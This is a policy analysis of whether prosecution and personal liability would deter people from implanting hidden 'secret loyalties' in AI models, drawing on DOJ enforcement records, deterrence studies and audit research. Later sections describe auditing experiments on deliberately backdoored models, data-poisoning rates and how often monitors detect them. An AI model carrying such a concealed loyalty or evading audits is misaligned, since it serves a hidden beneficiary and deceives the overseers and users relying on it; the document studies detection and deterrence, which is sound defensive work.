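Accenture is the nearest real example, although the employee prosecutors charged, Hillmer, was a manager. In a 2023 financial filing, the company disclosed a Justice Department investigation into whether any of its staff had given inaccurate information to an assessor working for the government, and whether one of its services had fully implemented the required security controls. After Hillmer's indictment, Accenture told reporters that it had brought the matter to the government "following an internal review" and had cooperated extensively, according to Washington Technology.

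So far the case resembles the trade the policy describes, since prosecutors have charged a former manager but not the company. But Accenture has not said publicly which employees it identified or what evidence it supplied, and its statement to reporters did not mention a declination. The company also came forward by 2023, so it could not have been responding to the policies of 2025 and 2026.

Hillmer, who denies the charges, might argue at trial that her former employer had a reason to blame her. A company that earns leniency by supplying evidence about individuals may be tempted to present a wider failure as the work of one person. Yates foresaw this and told prosecutors to compare a company's account with the results of their own investigation, in case the company had played down anyone's role. In a case about an AI model, they would need their own technical experts to make that comparison,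 because the company's staff understand the training process far better than prosecutors do.

### When the wrongdoer decides whether to disclose

The policy is much less useful if the implanter is the chief executive. A declination would protect the company but not the chief executive, and to get one the company would have to give prosecutors the evidence against that executive. A chief executive who controls the decision will therefore almost certainly not disclose.

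The board could overrule the chief executive if it knew about the loyalty. Its members have good reason to save the company even if doing so harms the chief executive, but they depend heavily on management for information. In its policy, the Criminal Division tries to reduce this problem by counting the compliance team's access to the board as one sign of an effective programme, but that access helps only if the team has found something. A sole owner may have no independent board to answer to.

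A small group of senior staff could have similar control. A member who runs security monitoring can close an internal investigation before it reaches the board. Any member might want to confess before the others do, but the March policy gives no assurance about what would happen to that person.

An employee outside the group might report the loyalty to the company and the Department. The company can still qualify for a declination if it discloses the misconduct as soon as it reasonably can, and within 120 days of receiving the internal report. This gives an honest board a reason to act quickly, but a chief executive who ordered the loyalty and receives the report learns that someone has noticed and has time to retire the model and delete the training data. Deleting the data could be a further crime, but it might also make the original crime impossible to prove.

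If a government official ordered the loyalty, the company would be reporting that person to the official's own government, and the official might influence what happened next.

### How often individuals pay

In October 2021 the Department launched the Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative, which uses the False Claims Act against contractors and grant recipients that misrepresent their cybersecurity. Hogan Lovells (2026) counts 16 settlements by the end of 2025, worth more than $80 million. Seven of these, worth nearly $50 million, came in 2025. HaystackID's *The DOJ's Cyber FCA Playbook Is Working as Enforcement Triples* counts nine settlements worth more than $52 million, but it uses the government's fiscal year, which ends in September. Another settlement in June 2026 brings the total to at least 17.

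Only one of these settlements appears to have required an individual, Jeremy Spinks, to pay. He was the manager, half-owner and sole employee of Jelly Bean Communications Design, which ran a website where Florida parents applied for children's health insurance. He had signed a contract promising secure hosting. The government alleged that the company had not updated some of the site's software since November 2013. In December 2020 it emerged that hackers had got into more than 500,000 applications.

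In 2023 Spinks and the company agreed to pay $293,771, according to the Department of Justice's *Jelly Bean Communications Design and its Manager Settle False Claims Act Liability*. HIPAA Journal reports that $130,565 of this was restitution. The settlement did not establish that either was liable. The case also avoided the problem Yates described, because the company had only one employee and there was no need to work out who knew about the old software.

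Individuals at larger companies have mostly avoided personal liability. The defence contractor MORSECORP had to give the government a score for its own cybersecurity. HaystackID says that a consultant told the company in July 2022 that its true score was -142, but that it did not correct the record until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. MORSECORP paid $4.6 million. An employee of the investment firm Gallant Capital Partners was allegedly involved in misconduct at Aero Turbine, a company Gallant owned. The two firms disclosed the problem themselves and together paid $1.75 million, about one and a half times the government's losses instead of the usual double. HaystackID does not mention a payment by any individual in either case.

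Security staff have been informants in these cases more often than defendants. People who sue on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act typically receive 15 to 30% of the money recovered. MORSECORP's head of security started the case against the company, and a former engineering director at Raytheon received more than $1.5 million from that company's settlement. If a company has made a false claim about a model to a federal customer, a colleague who discovers that an engineer has tampered with the model therefore has a financial reason to report it.

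Criminal charges are rarer still. Hogan Lovells says that the Department has enforced its cyber-fraud initiative "almost exclusively" through civil cases, and Foley's *DOJ Charges Former Executive in Criminal Case Alleging Cybersecurity Compliance Fraud* presents the Hillmer indictment as a step beyond civil enforcement. Hillmer appears to be the only person prosecutors have criminally charged over a contractor's security claims since the initiative began. Joe Sullivan's case began before the initiative and concerned a federal investigation of Uber, not a sale to the government.

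Foreign bribery cases show that prosecutors can charge people more often than this. In his 2018 speech, Rosenstein said that over the previous year the Department had settled eight bribery cases with companies and announced charges against more than 30 individuals, or about four per company. Nineteen individuals were convicted in the same period. The comparison is a little unfair to the cyber-fraud initiative, because civil lawyers run it and cannot bring criminal charges. Bribes also leave a trail of payments, while the only evidence of a false security claim may be a document that many people edited.

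Rosenstein said that white-collar prosecutions had risen in 2018, to more than 6,500 defendants. Four years later, Monaco acknowledged that corporate criminal prosecutions had declined over the previous decade, according to Willkie's *US Deputy AG Monaco discusses changes in the DOJ's approach* (2022). Both could be right, because they were measuring different things. Neither statement shows how many defendants were senior executives, and most of the white-collar defendants may not have worked for a large company.

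### The new fraud division

In January 2026, Vice President JD Vance announced a new Justice Department division for national fraud enforcement, with criminal and civil powers. In March, President Trump set up a fraud task force led by Vance. HaystackID notes that both could support cybersecurity cases, although neither was created specifically for them.

National Law Review's *A Growing Trend* (2026) reports that the government now presents cybersecurity cases as part of this wider campaign. Its main example is a settlement announced on 18 June 2026. A Navy contractor had scored its own security at 110, the maximum, on a scale that runs down to -203. Government assessors later scored it at -170, and the contractor agreed to pay $507,144. No whistleblower seems to have been involved, which suggests officials are checking at least some of these claims themselves.

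That is useful, since a false claim about an AI model could also go unnoticed if the government waited for an insider to report it. But the settlement was civil and involved a company, and the National Law Review does not say that the new division handled it or name any cybersecurity case the division has brought. The division has not yet visibly changed the risk for individuals who make false security claims.

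### Promises and prosecutions

Yates said in 2015 that the Department could not let the "flesh-and-blood people" responsible for misconduct walk away while shareholders paid, according to JD Supra's *Pointing the Finger*. Rosenstein called pursuing individuals a top priority in every corporate investigation, and Monaco called it the Department's first priority in corporate criminal matters. Critics can fairly ask why these promises have produced so few cases against executives, since the cyber-fraud record includes at least 17 settlements but only one individual who paid and one indictment.

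The Justice Department's main argument for leniency towards companies is that it helps prosecutors reach individuals. Announcing the March 2026 policy, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche said that its incentives encourage companies to come forward "so that we may hold accountable the individual wrongdoers". The Department also argues that early disclosure lets it pursue those people quickly. Lisa Monaco, then Deputy Attorney General, acknowledged in 2021 that cases against senior executives are hard and that the government would sometimes lose them. The following year, it lost its case against Mark Forkner, a Boeing pilot who was not an executive.

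Blanche's argument is plausible for junior and middle-ranking employees, because a company's leaders lose little by turning them in. It is much weaker for the leaders, who would have to volunteer evidence against themselves. Hillmer's case fits the argument, but one indictment is weak evidence that the trade works. The Department publishes its declinations, so researchers could count how many led to charges against individuals and check how senior those individuals were.

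## What studies show about deterring individuals with personal liability

The Justice Department pursues individuals partly to deter others. Too few people have faced punishment over false security claims for researchers to test directly whether this works. Security chiefs' alarm after the SEC sued Timothy Brown suggests that personal liability frightens people, but not that it makes their companies' claims more accurate. Better evidence comes from other fields, mainly policing, corporate crime and auditing.

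### Certain punishments and severe ones

Economists often measure a threat by its *expected sanction*, the size of the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Suppose a false statement carries five years in prison and investigators discover one lie in five. If prosecutors charge half of the liars discovered and convict half of those charged, a liar has a 5% chance of prison and an expected sanction of three months. By this measure, the government could double the threat either by doubling the sentence or by discovering twice as many lies.

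People do not seem to respond equally to the two changes. In *Deterrence*, a review of the research, the criminologist Nagin identifies five studies of imprisonment that he finds convincing. In a randomised trial, the threat of imminent jail, even for a short time, strongly motivated people to pay overdue court fines. California's "three strikes" law, which threatened 25 years or more for a third serious offence, had a moderate effect. People with two strikes had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people whose second trial had ended in a lesser conviction.

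The other three studies found no effect on crime. Much longer federal sentences for gun crime did not visibly reduce gun homicides in Richmond, Virginia. In Florida, offending did not fall noticeably at 18, when young people move to the adult courts and face harsher penalties. A national survey found that young men expected a higher chance of jail once they reached adult age (5.2 percentage points higher for car theft), but it found no convincing sign that they committed fewer crimes.

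Nagin concludes that adding years to an already long sentence deters few people, if any. He also refines the old claim that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity. To punish offenders, the authorities must catch, prosecute, convict and sentence them, and nearly all the good evidence is about catching them. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), based on an earlier review by Nagin, makes the same case to lawmakers. If the finding about long sentences holds for fraud, raising the 20-year maximum for wire fraud would deter very few people.

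One reason may be that much of the harm to an offender comes early. Someone who is arrested can lose their job and the respect of friends and family, whatever sentence follows. That fits Brown's experience, since the SEC's case harmed him long before it collapsed. An indictment may be most of the punishment for an executive with a good salary and a public reputation.

The research on catching offenders applies less clearly to offices. Nagin's strongest evidence is about visible police, whose presence deters people from committing crimes. When the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply, but crimes like fraud were less affected. No one watches employees fill out a compliance questionnaire, although regular inspections of a company's training records might have an effect similar to that of visible police.

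The speed of punishment may also matter. Tyler (2025) ranks it second, behind likelihood and ahead of severity. Nagin is more doubtful, because someone facing prison may prefer either to delay it or to get it over with. If Tyler is right, security cases are a poor deterrent, since Joe Sullivan's appeals ended almost ten years after the breach he concealed.

### Reviews of corporate crime

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) covers 265 studies of whether laws, punishments and regulation reduce corporate crime. Some studies used official records of offences such as pollution, while others used surveys asking people what they had done, or what they would do in an imagined situation. The search for studies ended in the summer of 2012.

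Punishment had little measurable effect on individuals. In 11 comparisons, the average correlation between punishment and lawful behaviour was 0.029, which accounts for less than 0.1% of the differences in people's behaviour. In six other comparisons, which used a different measure, the average effect was 0.03 standard deviations. Neither average differed significantly from zero, and the margins of error allowed for either a modest deterrent effect or a slight increase in offending.

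Combining laws, punishments and regulation worked a little better, with an average correlation of 0.096 with lawful behaviour across five comparisons of individuals. This was statistically significant but accounts for less than 1% of the variation in behaviour. Regulatory policy, which includes inspections, also seemed to deter individuals, though only four small sets of results supported this. Simpson and colleagues suggest that managers may respond to regulators they know personally, or may worry about being reprimanded or dismissed if their part of the company breaks the rules.

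These averages are more likely to overstate deterrence than to understate it, because the weaker studies generally found larger effects. Where Simpson and colleagues could compare designs, non-experimental studies showed more deterrence than experiments did. Studies based on self-reports also tended to show more deterrence than those based on official data. But official data can understate deterrence, because they record only discovered offences, so tougher enforcement can make crime appear to rise even while it is falling.

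The review also combined very different offences. Almost half of its results were about environmental crimes and 30% were about financial ones. People who lie to customers about software security might respond to punishment differently from people who commit either kind of crime.

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a second analysis by four of the same researchers, used 80 results from 58 studies. Again, punishment alone had no significant effect, while combinations of measures deterred both individuals and companies. The researchers recommend consistent inspections along with some education and cooperation. 3ie, which appraises such reviews, has high confidence in the earlier review by Simpson and colleagues but low confidence in this one, so the earlier, more hesitant findings probably deserve more weight.

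The two reviews give little reason to expect much from prosecutions where nobody inspects. They do not show that prosecuting executives is useless, however. A company may take an inspector more seriously because prosecutors occasionally charge someone, and that would appear in the data as an effect of combining inspections with prosecutions.

### When audit partners must give their names

Auditing provides a more direct test of personal responsibility because several countries changed a single rule on a known date. An accounting firm puts one partner in charge of each public company audit, but in some countries the audit report traditionally carried only the firm's name, so investors could not easily tell which partner was responsible. Regulators hoped partners would take more care if outsiders could connect them with a bad audit.

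Britain required lead audit partners to sign audit reports in their own names for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared audits from the year before the rule with audits from its first year. It also compared British companies with matched companies in the United States and elsewhere in Europe.

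Audit quality seemed to improve. Auditors qualified their reports, or stated reservations about the accounts, more often. Companies were less likely to meet an earnings target by a narrow margin, a common sign that managers have adjusted the figures. *Abnormal accruals* fell significantly. These are the part of reported profit that rests on accounting judgements and that a company's business does not explain. Audit fees rose, perhaps because partners did more work or wanted payment for the extra risk.

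The American rule was weaker. In 2009 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of American public companies, suggested that partners sign audit reports in their own names. Accounting firms objected that this would expose partners to more lawsuits. After years of argument, the PCAOB compromised by requiring firms to name the partner in a separate filing, Form AP. The requirement took effect on 31 January 2017, and the form is due within 35 days after the audit report first appears in an SEC filing. The partner still signs the report only in the firm's name.

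*What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) studied the first five months of that rule, using samples of roughly 2,200 to 3,200 companies. A simple comparison with the previous year gave mostly encouraging results. Abnormal accruals and a score that predicts misstatements both fell, although auditors seemed more likely to issue a wrong opinion on companies' internal controls.

Cunningham and colleagues then checked whether the same changes had occurred where the new rule should have made little difference. One comparison group was large companies that had already named their audit partners in published material from shareholder meetings. Another was companies whose audit reports came out just before the rule began. Most of the apparent effects disappeared in these comparisons, and eight of the nine measures of quality showed no significant change that the rule could explain.

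The exception was that companies recorded bad news in their profits sooner. Abnormal accruals also fell at companies with weak internal controls or a high risk of lawsuits, where a partner has the most to fear from a bad audit. Audit fees rose about 4% relative to companies that had already named their partners, but not relative to the other comparison group.

### Why the British and American results differ

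The two studies share a researcher, Chan Li, so rivalry between academic camps is unlikely to explain their different results. The difference is also too large to be explained by a small American sample. In Britain, abnormal accruals fell by 0.041, on a scale where 0.01 usually means 1% of a company's assets. In the United States, the change relative to companies that had already named their partners was probably between a fall of 0.019 and a rise of 0.014, so a small improvement is possible, but one as large as Britain's is unlikely.

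Cunningham and colleagues suggest that American partners already felt accountable, because the PCAOB could penalise them and investors could sue. Britain did not allow class actions, so signing may have increased what British partners had to lose by more than it did for Americans. Their other explanation is that a name in a separate online form has less psychological effect than a signature on the report itself.

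Studies from other countries are somewhat hard to reconcile with either explanation. The Netherlands began requiring the engagement partner's actual signature. *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate* (Blay, Notbohm and colleagues, 2014) compared Dutch audits before and after the change, and with British audits. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the study found no substantial change in quality.

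Canada allowed an even better comparison, because it introduced three forms of identification for different groups of companies over ten years. Auditors in Quebec had to put the partner's permit number in the report. Canadian companies also listed in the United States came under Form AP, and a later rule required the partner's name in other listed companies' audit reports. In *Engagement partner identification format and audit quality*, Bédard, Brousseau and Sirois (2024) used eight measures of quality in each of four tests, including one of long-term effects. Only three of the 32 results were significant, all of them improvements. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results at the usual 5% threshold and about three at 10%.

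Bédard and colleagues also point out that the British signature rule arrived soon after the 2008 financial crisis and alongside other changes to company law. Auditors had good reason to be careful that year whether or not they signed. Carcello and Li's foreign comparison groups would correct for the crisis only if it affected auditors similarly in each country, and they would not correct for the other legal changes in Britain. The crisis and these legal changes seem the most likely explanation for much of the British result, though the signature may have helped a little.

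Some American researchers are more optimistic. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found that audits were better, quicker and more expensive in the first year of Form AP. But Cunningham and colleagues describe an earlier version of the paper that compared companies only with their own past, so it could not separate the rule's effects from those of other changes in the economy. *Does the Disclosure of an Audit Engagement Partner's Name Improve the Audit* (2021) followed companies for up to three years after the rule and also found some improvement, but the improvement was not statistically significant when the comparison group was British companies.

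Naming people can also make them defensive. *U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting* (2022) found that once partners were named, auditors became more likely to warn that a company might not survive, and more of these warnings were false alarms. A partner who fears blame for missing a failure may warn too often and harm healthy companies. A security chief with the same fear might fill a customer's questionnaire with so many caveats that the answers become useless.

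Newer evidence comes from a related rule that made American audit firms disclose how long they had worked for each client. *Audit regulation and auditors’ behaviour* (2025) found some evidence that the rule led to more cautious accounts and better audits, even where the firm had not worked for the client long. This supports the idea that auditors respond to public scrutiny, but the rule required disclosure only about firms and did not identify individual auditors.

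Naming the person who signs a security attestation may give them little extra reason to be careful if customers never look up the name. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024) notes that early studies found no significant market reaction when the PCAOB published audit partners' names. A prosecutor or future employer might look up the signer, but probably only after something has gone wrong.

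### Executives who certify their accounts

When the PCAOB first suggested signatures for audit partners, it compared them to the certifications that executives were already signing under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Congress passed that law in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to certify its periodic reports, so that they cannot easily claim to have left the numbers to others. According to the defence firm The Federal Criminal Attorneys, an executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million for doing so wilfully.

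The first major trial was that of Richard Scrushy, the founder and former chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth. A grand jury in Alabama charged him in 2003 over an accounting fraud of about $2.7 billion. One count accused him of certifying a false quarterly report, and another of causing the chief financial officer and Scrushy's successor as chief executive to certify the next one, much as an engineer might cause a security chief to sign a false claim. All five people who had served as HealthSouth's chief financial officer pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud, but the jury acquitted Scrushy on all counts in June 2005.

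Scrushy's lawyers said the finance chiefs were lying in the hope of lighter sentences, and jurors had to decide whether to believe them. Scrushy's signature proved that he had certified the report, but not that he knew it was false. *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected*, in The New York Sun, cites one observer who said the government had wrongly assumed it had a "slam-dunk" and another who thought it had brought too many charges. In 2009 an Alabama judge, applying the lower civil standard of proof, ordered Scrushy to pay shareholders nearly $2.9 billion.

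The SEC has hardly ever relied solely on its separate civil rule on certification. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Unflexed Muscle* (2025), in more than 20 years the SEC had never brought a case solely because an executive certified a report negligently, and had apparently brought only one solely because an executive did so knowingly. It often adds a certification claim to a larger case and settles the two together, but if the executive fights, it pursues a fraud claim as well. The article concludes that the certification rule has had little effect, if any, on which cases the SEC brings or how they end.

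These figures measure enforcement, so the rule might still deter people. If certification made executives check their accounts properly, there would be fewer false certificates to punish. Sub-certifications like the ones Brown signed may have prevented some errors, if managers checked their own areas before signing. But an executive who knows the enforcement record would see a very severe maximum penalty and very little chance of receiving it, the combination that Nagin's review suggests deters least.

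### Did the Yates memo change anything?

There does not seem to be a good study of whether the Yates memo of 2015 deterred anyone. Such a study would be difficult because the memo applied to every company in the country on the same day, which leaves researchers no unaffected group to compare, and because the Justice Department relaxed the policy only three years later. Counting prosecutions would not settle the question, since an increase could mean either that the policy was working or that more people were breaking the law.

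The law professor Brandon Garrett found in *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015) that prosecutors had charged individuals in only about a third of the cases they settled with companies between 2001 and 2014. Even a large increase from that low rate would have left many people with a fair chance of avoiding charges after their company had settled.

Beale (2016), in *Corporate Criminal Liability and the Yates Memo*, argues that individual accountability serves the public's interest in justice, whether or not it deters. Personal liability could be worth having even if it prevented few crimes, but it would then be an unreliable safeguard.

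### Does signing make people honest?

Some officials hoped that signing would itself make people more truthful. In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people were more honest if they signed a form before filling it in. In a laboratory experiment, they paid participants to solve puzzles and let them report their own scores. Of those who signed at the top, 37% cheated, compared with 79% of those who signed at the bottom. In a second study, customers of a car insurer who signed first reported driving about 10% more miles, although higher mileage could raise their premiums.

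The finding was attractive because moving a signature line costs almost nothing, and several government agencies tried the change. But in 2020 the same five researchers and two colleagues reported that they could not reproduce it. They found no effect in five experiments on variations of the idea, with 4,559 participants, or in a close repeat of the laboratory study, with 1,235. They also noticed that the insurer's two groups of customers had reported very different mileages before the study began, which should not happen if the groups are assigned at random.

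In August 2021 the research blog Data Colada published evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data. The journal retracted the 2012 paper the following month.

An agency therefore has no good reason to expect people to be more honest if they sign at the top of its form rather than the bottom. The experiments mainly compared signing first with signing last, so they do not show whether asking for a signature is better than not asking. A signature is still useful as evidence, because it identifies who made the claim.

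### Who actually pays

When individuals are held personally liable, someone else often pays. A company can *indemnify* its people, meaning it covers their legal costs and sometimes what they owe. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, generally allows this if the person acted in good faith and reasonably believed that the conduct was not against the company's interests. In a criminal case, the person must also have had no reasonable cause to think the conduct was unlawful.

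The company can pay the lawyers long before anyone decides whether those conditions hold, as SolarWinds did for Brown. The person usually has to promise to repay the money if they turn out not to qualify. An engineer may have less protection than a security chief, because company rules often guarantee this help to directors and officers but leave it optional for other employees.

Most large companies also buy *directors' and officers' insurance*. It pays legal costs, settlements and damages, including when the company is bankrupt or refuses to help. The policies exclude deliberate fraud, but the insurer normally keeps paying until a court has made a final finding of it. Some policies define "officer" too narrowly to include a security chief, who may discover this only after someone sues.

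Settlement completes the executive's protection because defendants in civil cases commonly settle without admitting wrongdoing, as Jeremy Spinks did over his company's insecure website. Without an admission or a court's finding, the insurer cannot refuse payment on the grounds of proven fraud, and the executive can tell the next employer that nobody proved anything.

These arrangements have protected company directors well. In *Outside Director Liability* (2006), Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies, meaning those who were not also executives, had paid anything from their own pockets. Executives are more exposed, since they know more and regulators sue them more often, but the same insurance usually covers them.

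There are good reasons to allow all this. Few sensible people would take a job as a security chief if they could lose their house over one mistaken lawsuit, and innocent defendants need lawyers as much as guilty ones do. But it means that a large civil claim may be much less frightening than you would expect from the amount claimed.

The SEC limits this protection by normally requiring defendants who settle to promise not to recover a civil penalty from an employer or insurer. A criminal fine for a knowing lie is also hard to pass on, because someone convicted under section 1001 knew that the conduct was unlawful and can hardly meet Delaware's condition. A sympathetic employer might still help in another way, such as with a generous severance payment.

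Executives must serve prison sentences themselves, and insurance does not remove a criminal record, a ban on running public companies or debarment from government contracts, or restore a lost security clearance. It also does little about the years a case takes or the strain of being a defendant. Some of these burdens fall on people who are never found liable, so they are effective at frightening people but poor at singling out the guilty.

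### The people these studies observed

Most of the evidence about personal responsibility comes from people with careers to protect. Audit partners earn a good living from their reputation for careful work and expect to keep auditing other companies, and the executives who certified accounts had salaries, bonuses and professional standing at stake. The decisions studied were mostly matters of degree, such as whether to do more checking or challenge an optimistic estimate.

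Simpson and colleagues defined corporate crime as crime by a company, or by employees acting on its behalf, and left out offences with a largely personal motive. Their review covered a manager who hides pollution to save the company money, but not an employee who sabotages the company for private reasons.

Nagin's subjects were mostly street offenders. Many already had criminal records, some faced decades in prison, and the police could usually tell that a crime had taken place. The signing experiments dealt with small lies about puzzle scores and mileage, told by people who stood to gain a few dollars or cheaper insurance.

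## Would liability deter the people able to implant a secret loyalty?

Most of the people in those studies wanted money or a good career. Someone who implants a secret loyalty in an AI system may instead want control of a government or an advantage for a foreign country. If the plot succeeds, the beneficiary may be in charge of the prosecutors. A simple calculation shows how much these differences weaken the threat of prison.

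### What an implanter risks

Before an implanter goes to prison, someone must detect the loyalty, investigators must trace it to the implanter, prosecutors must bring charges, and a court must convict. The expected sanction is the chance of each step, multiplied together and then by the sentence:

expected sanction = detection × attribution × charge × conviction × sentence

Nobody has measured these chances for secret loyalties, so any values are illustrative. Suppose the chance of detection is 0.3, and the chances of the later steps, if the earlier ones have happened, are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. Suppose the sentence is ten years, the maximum for major fraud. The expected sanction is then 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.6 years, or about seven months.

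The chance of going to prison at all is 6%. The chance of losing a job and a reputation is higher, at 15%, because that requires only detection and attribution.

A 10% improvement in any one term raises the expected sanction by 10%, but some terms have more room to improve than others:

| Change | Expected sanction |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.6 years |
| Auditors detect every loyalty | 2 years |
| Investigators trace every detected loyalty to its implanter | 1.2 years |
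| Prosecutors charge every implanter they identify | 1.2 years |
| Courts convict everyone charged | 0.75 years |
| The sentence doubles to 20 years | 1.2 years |

Detection has the most room. Doubling the sentence looks useful here, but Nagin's review suggests that longer sentences deter few people.

The calculation so far assumes that the law can still punish the implanter after the plot succeeds. If success would put the implanter out of reach, they face the sanction only if the plot fails. With an even chance of success, the expected sanction falls to 0.3 years. An implanter who is 90% confident of success faces 0.06 years, or about three weeks. (The 0.3 is now the chance that someone detects the loyalty if the plot fails.)

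An implanter would compare this risk with the possible gain. If *p* is the chance of success and the sanction after failure is 0.6 years, the threat deters only someone who values success at less than 0.6 × (1 − *p*) / *p* years of freedom. That is about 24 days with a 90% chance of success and 5.4 years, or 81 times as much, with a 10% chance. Perfect detection after a failed plot would raise either figure only about threefold, so the plot's chance of failure matters more than any of the legal terms. Early detection of a loyalty is especially valuable because it makes the plot fail and gives prosecutors a case.

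### How often auditors find a planted loyalty

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 models, each built with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Four of the models had a secret loyalty to Russia, subtly favouring its interests in discussions of policy. An automated investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

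The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58% with the best of 12 extra tools. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on conversation by more than about two percentage points. Tools that inspect a model's internal workings did worse overall than the best tools that only sample its answers, so full access to a model would not by itself solve the problem.

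These figures cover all 14 behaviours, some of which, such as constant flattery, show up in almost any conversation. A loyalty that appears only when certain subjects come up is probably harder to find. The investigator was also told that each model had a hidden behaviour, and it could succeed even if nine out of ten of its answers were wrong, whereas prosecutors would need one answer that they could prove. However, the investigator was a small 2025 model, and a stronger one would probably do better.

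In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, auditors who did not know the beneficiary found nothing, even when they knew what kind of conversation triggered the loyalty. An auditor could instead test suspected beneficiaries one by one. Lamerton and Roger suggest about 20 automated audits for each combination of beneficiary and possible trigger. Assuming 40 possible triggers, that would mean 20,000 audits for Banerjee's 25 most likely beneficiaries and 1.6 million for a list of 2,000. They think such a search would cost too much for even a fairly broad list of suspects, but a leading developer could probably afford to test Banerjee's 25.

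A positive audit result might still not convince a jury, because a defence lawyer would point out that a model can look loyal without having been trained to be. When the auditor knew both the beneficiary and the trigger, the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits before anyone had trained it to be loyal.

Lamerton and Roger's AI monitor of the training data did better, though it rated only 100 conversations from each dataset. Five of the seven conversations it rated most worrying were poisoned when one example in eight was poisoned, and one of the top three was when the rate was one in 32. Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker might be able to disguise the data.

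A 0.3 chance of detection may be reasonable for a model that skilled auditors examine closely, but it is too high for one whose auditors don't know whom to suspect. If the chance is 0.05, the expected sanction is about five weeks, even before allowing for the chance that the plot succeeds.

Attribution is a separate problem, because finding a secret loyalty does not show who implanted it. The beneficiary is an obvious suspect but may know nothing about it, since an admirer could have acted alone.

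### What an outsider can check

Most outsiders have less access to a commercial model than these researchers had to their own. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, claimed in August 2026 that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment", which seems to include secret loyalties, was low. The public version of its *Risk Report* (2026) spends less than a page on the claim, in a misalignment chapter of more than 60 pages.

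In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR, which evaluates AI models. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They thought the report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. They also came to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples it had left out of the public version.

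The reviewers could judge whether Anthropic's argument was coherent, but they could not check the records behind it. If someone inside a developer falsified such records, a review like this would probably repeat the error.

Greater access helps evaluators more than it helps the public. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared much more with the evaluators but redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

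Outsiders are best at checking specific facts. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) noticed that the company had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are too imprecise to verify or disprove. It is also very hard to prosecute someone for such a vague claim.

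### What an owner, a group or an engineer could lose

A chief executive who wants lasting power over a country would hardly be deterred by an expected sanction of 0.6 years. Such a person could lose a fortune, a reputation and a company, but only if the plot failed. The chief executive may well sign a security claim, but someone prepared to seize power is unlikely to hesitate to sign a false one.

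Liability could do more to deter a less ambitious plot. Suppose a chief executive wants a coding model to steer customers towards another company the executive owns. The executive would gain only money, and the risk of prison and of losing both companies could easily outweigh that.

The law works against a small group of senior staff who conspire mainly by giving them a reason to distrust each other. They may want different things, such as money, promotion or influence over how governments use AI, yet each must trust the others for years. All of them have well-paid jobs to lose, and one of them may sign a security representation. If five people each have an independent 5% chance of confessing in any year, the chance that at least one confesses within three years is 54%. Prosecutors can raise that chance by offering leniency to whoever confesses first.

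A lone engineer may act for money, for a cause or out of resentment, as Davis Lu apparently did. Engineers at AI companies have careers that an arrest would badly damage. An engineer working alone is also less likely to succeed, so the threat of punishment deters them more. But the engineer normally signs nothing that goes outside the company, and may not realise that the law on false statements applies to them.

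The threat is therefore probably strongest against people whose plots are small or likely to fail anyway.

### People who act for another country

An infiltrator may put the interests of a foreign state ahead of a career in the United States. The best evidence about such people comes from Katherine Herbig's Defense Department studies of Americans who spied on their own country. Her 2008 report for PERSEREC, one of the department's research centres, covers cases from 1947 to 2007. She found that money became less common as a main motive after 1990, while divided loyalties became more common.

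Herbig defines divided loyalties as allegiance to a foreign country or cause as well as, or in preference to, the United States. According to Washingtonian, divided loyalties were the only motive in 20% of cases before 1990 and in 57% afterwards. History News Network's *A Spy's Motivation* describes a similar rise, from fewer than one case in five to about half.

Foreign ties, however, are a poor way to identify spies. Secrecy News (2008) notes that 65% of American spies were born in the United States. A developer that refused to hire immigrants would miss most spies and turn away many loyal engineers.

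The people in Herbig's data spied even though espionage can carry a life sentence or, in some cases, the death penalty. A five-year sentence for a false statement would hardly have deterred them. But the data cover only people the authorities identified, so they cannot show how many others considered spying and decided against it.

Money still matters to some spies. *Why Spy?* (2017), an article in a CIA journal, separates the few who feel morally compelled to spy from those who act mainly out of self-interest. One of its examples is Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who asked the KGB for $50,000, later received $2 million, and was serving life without parole when the article appeared. A higher chance of being caught might deter someone like Ames, but probably not someone who believes they have a duty to another country.

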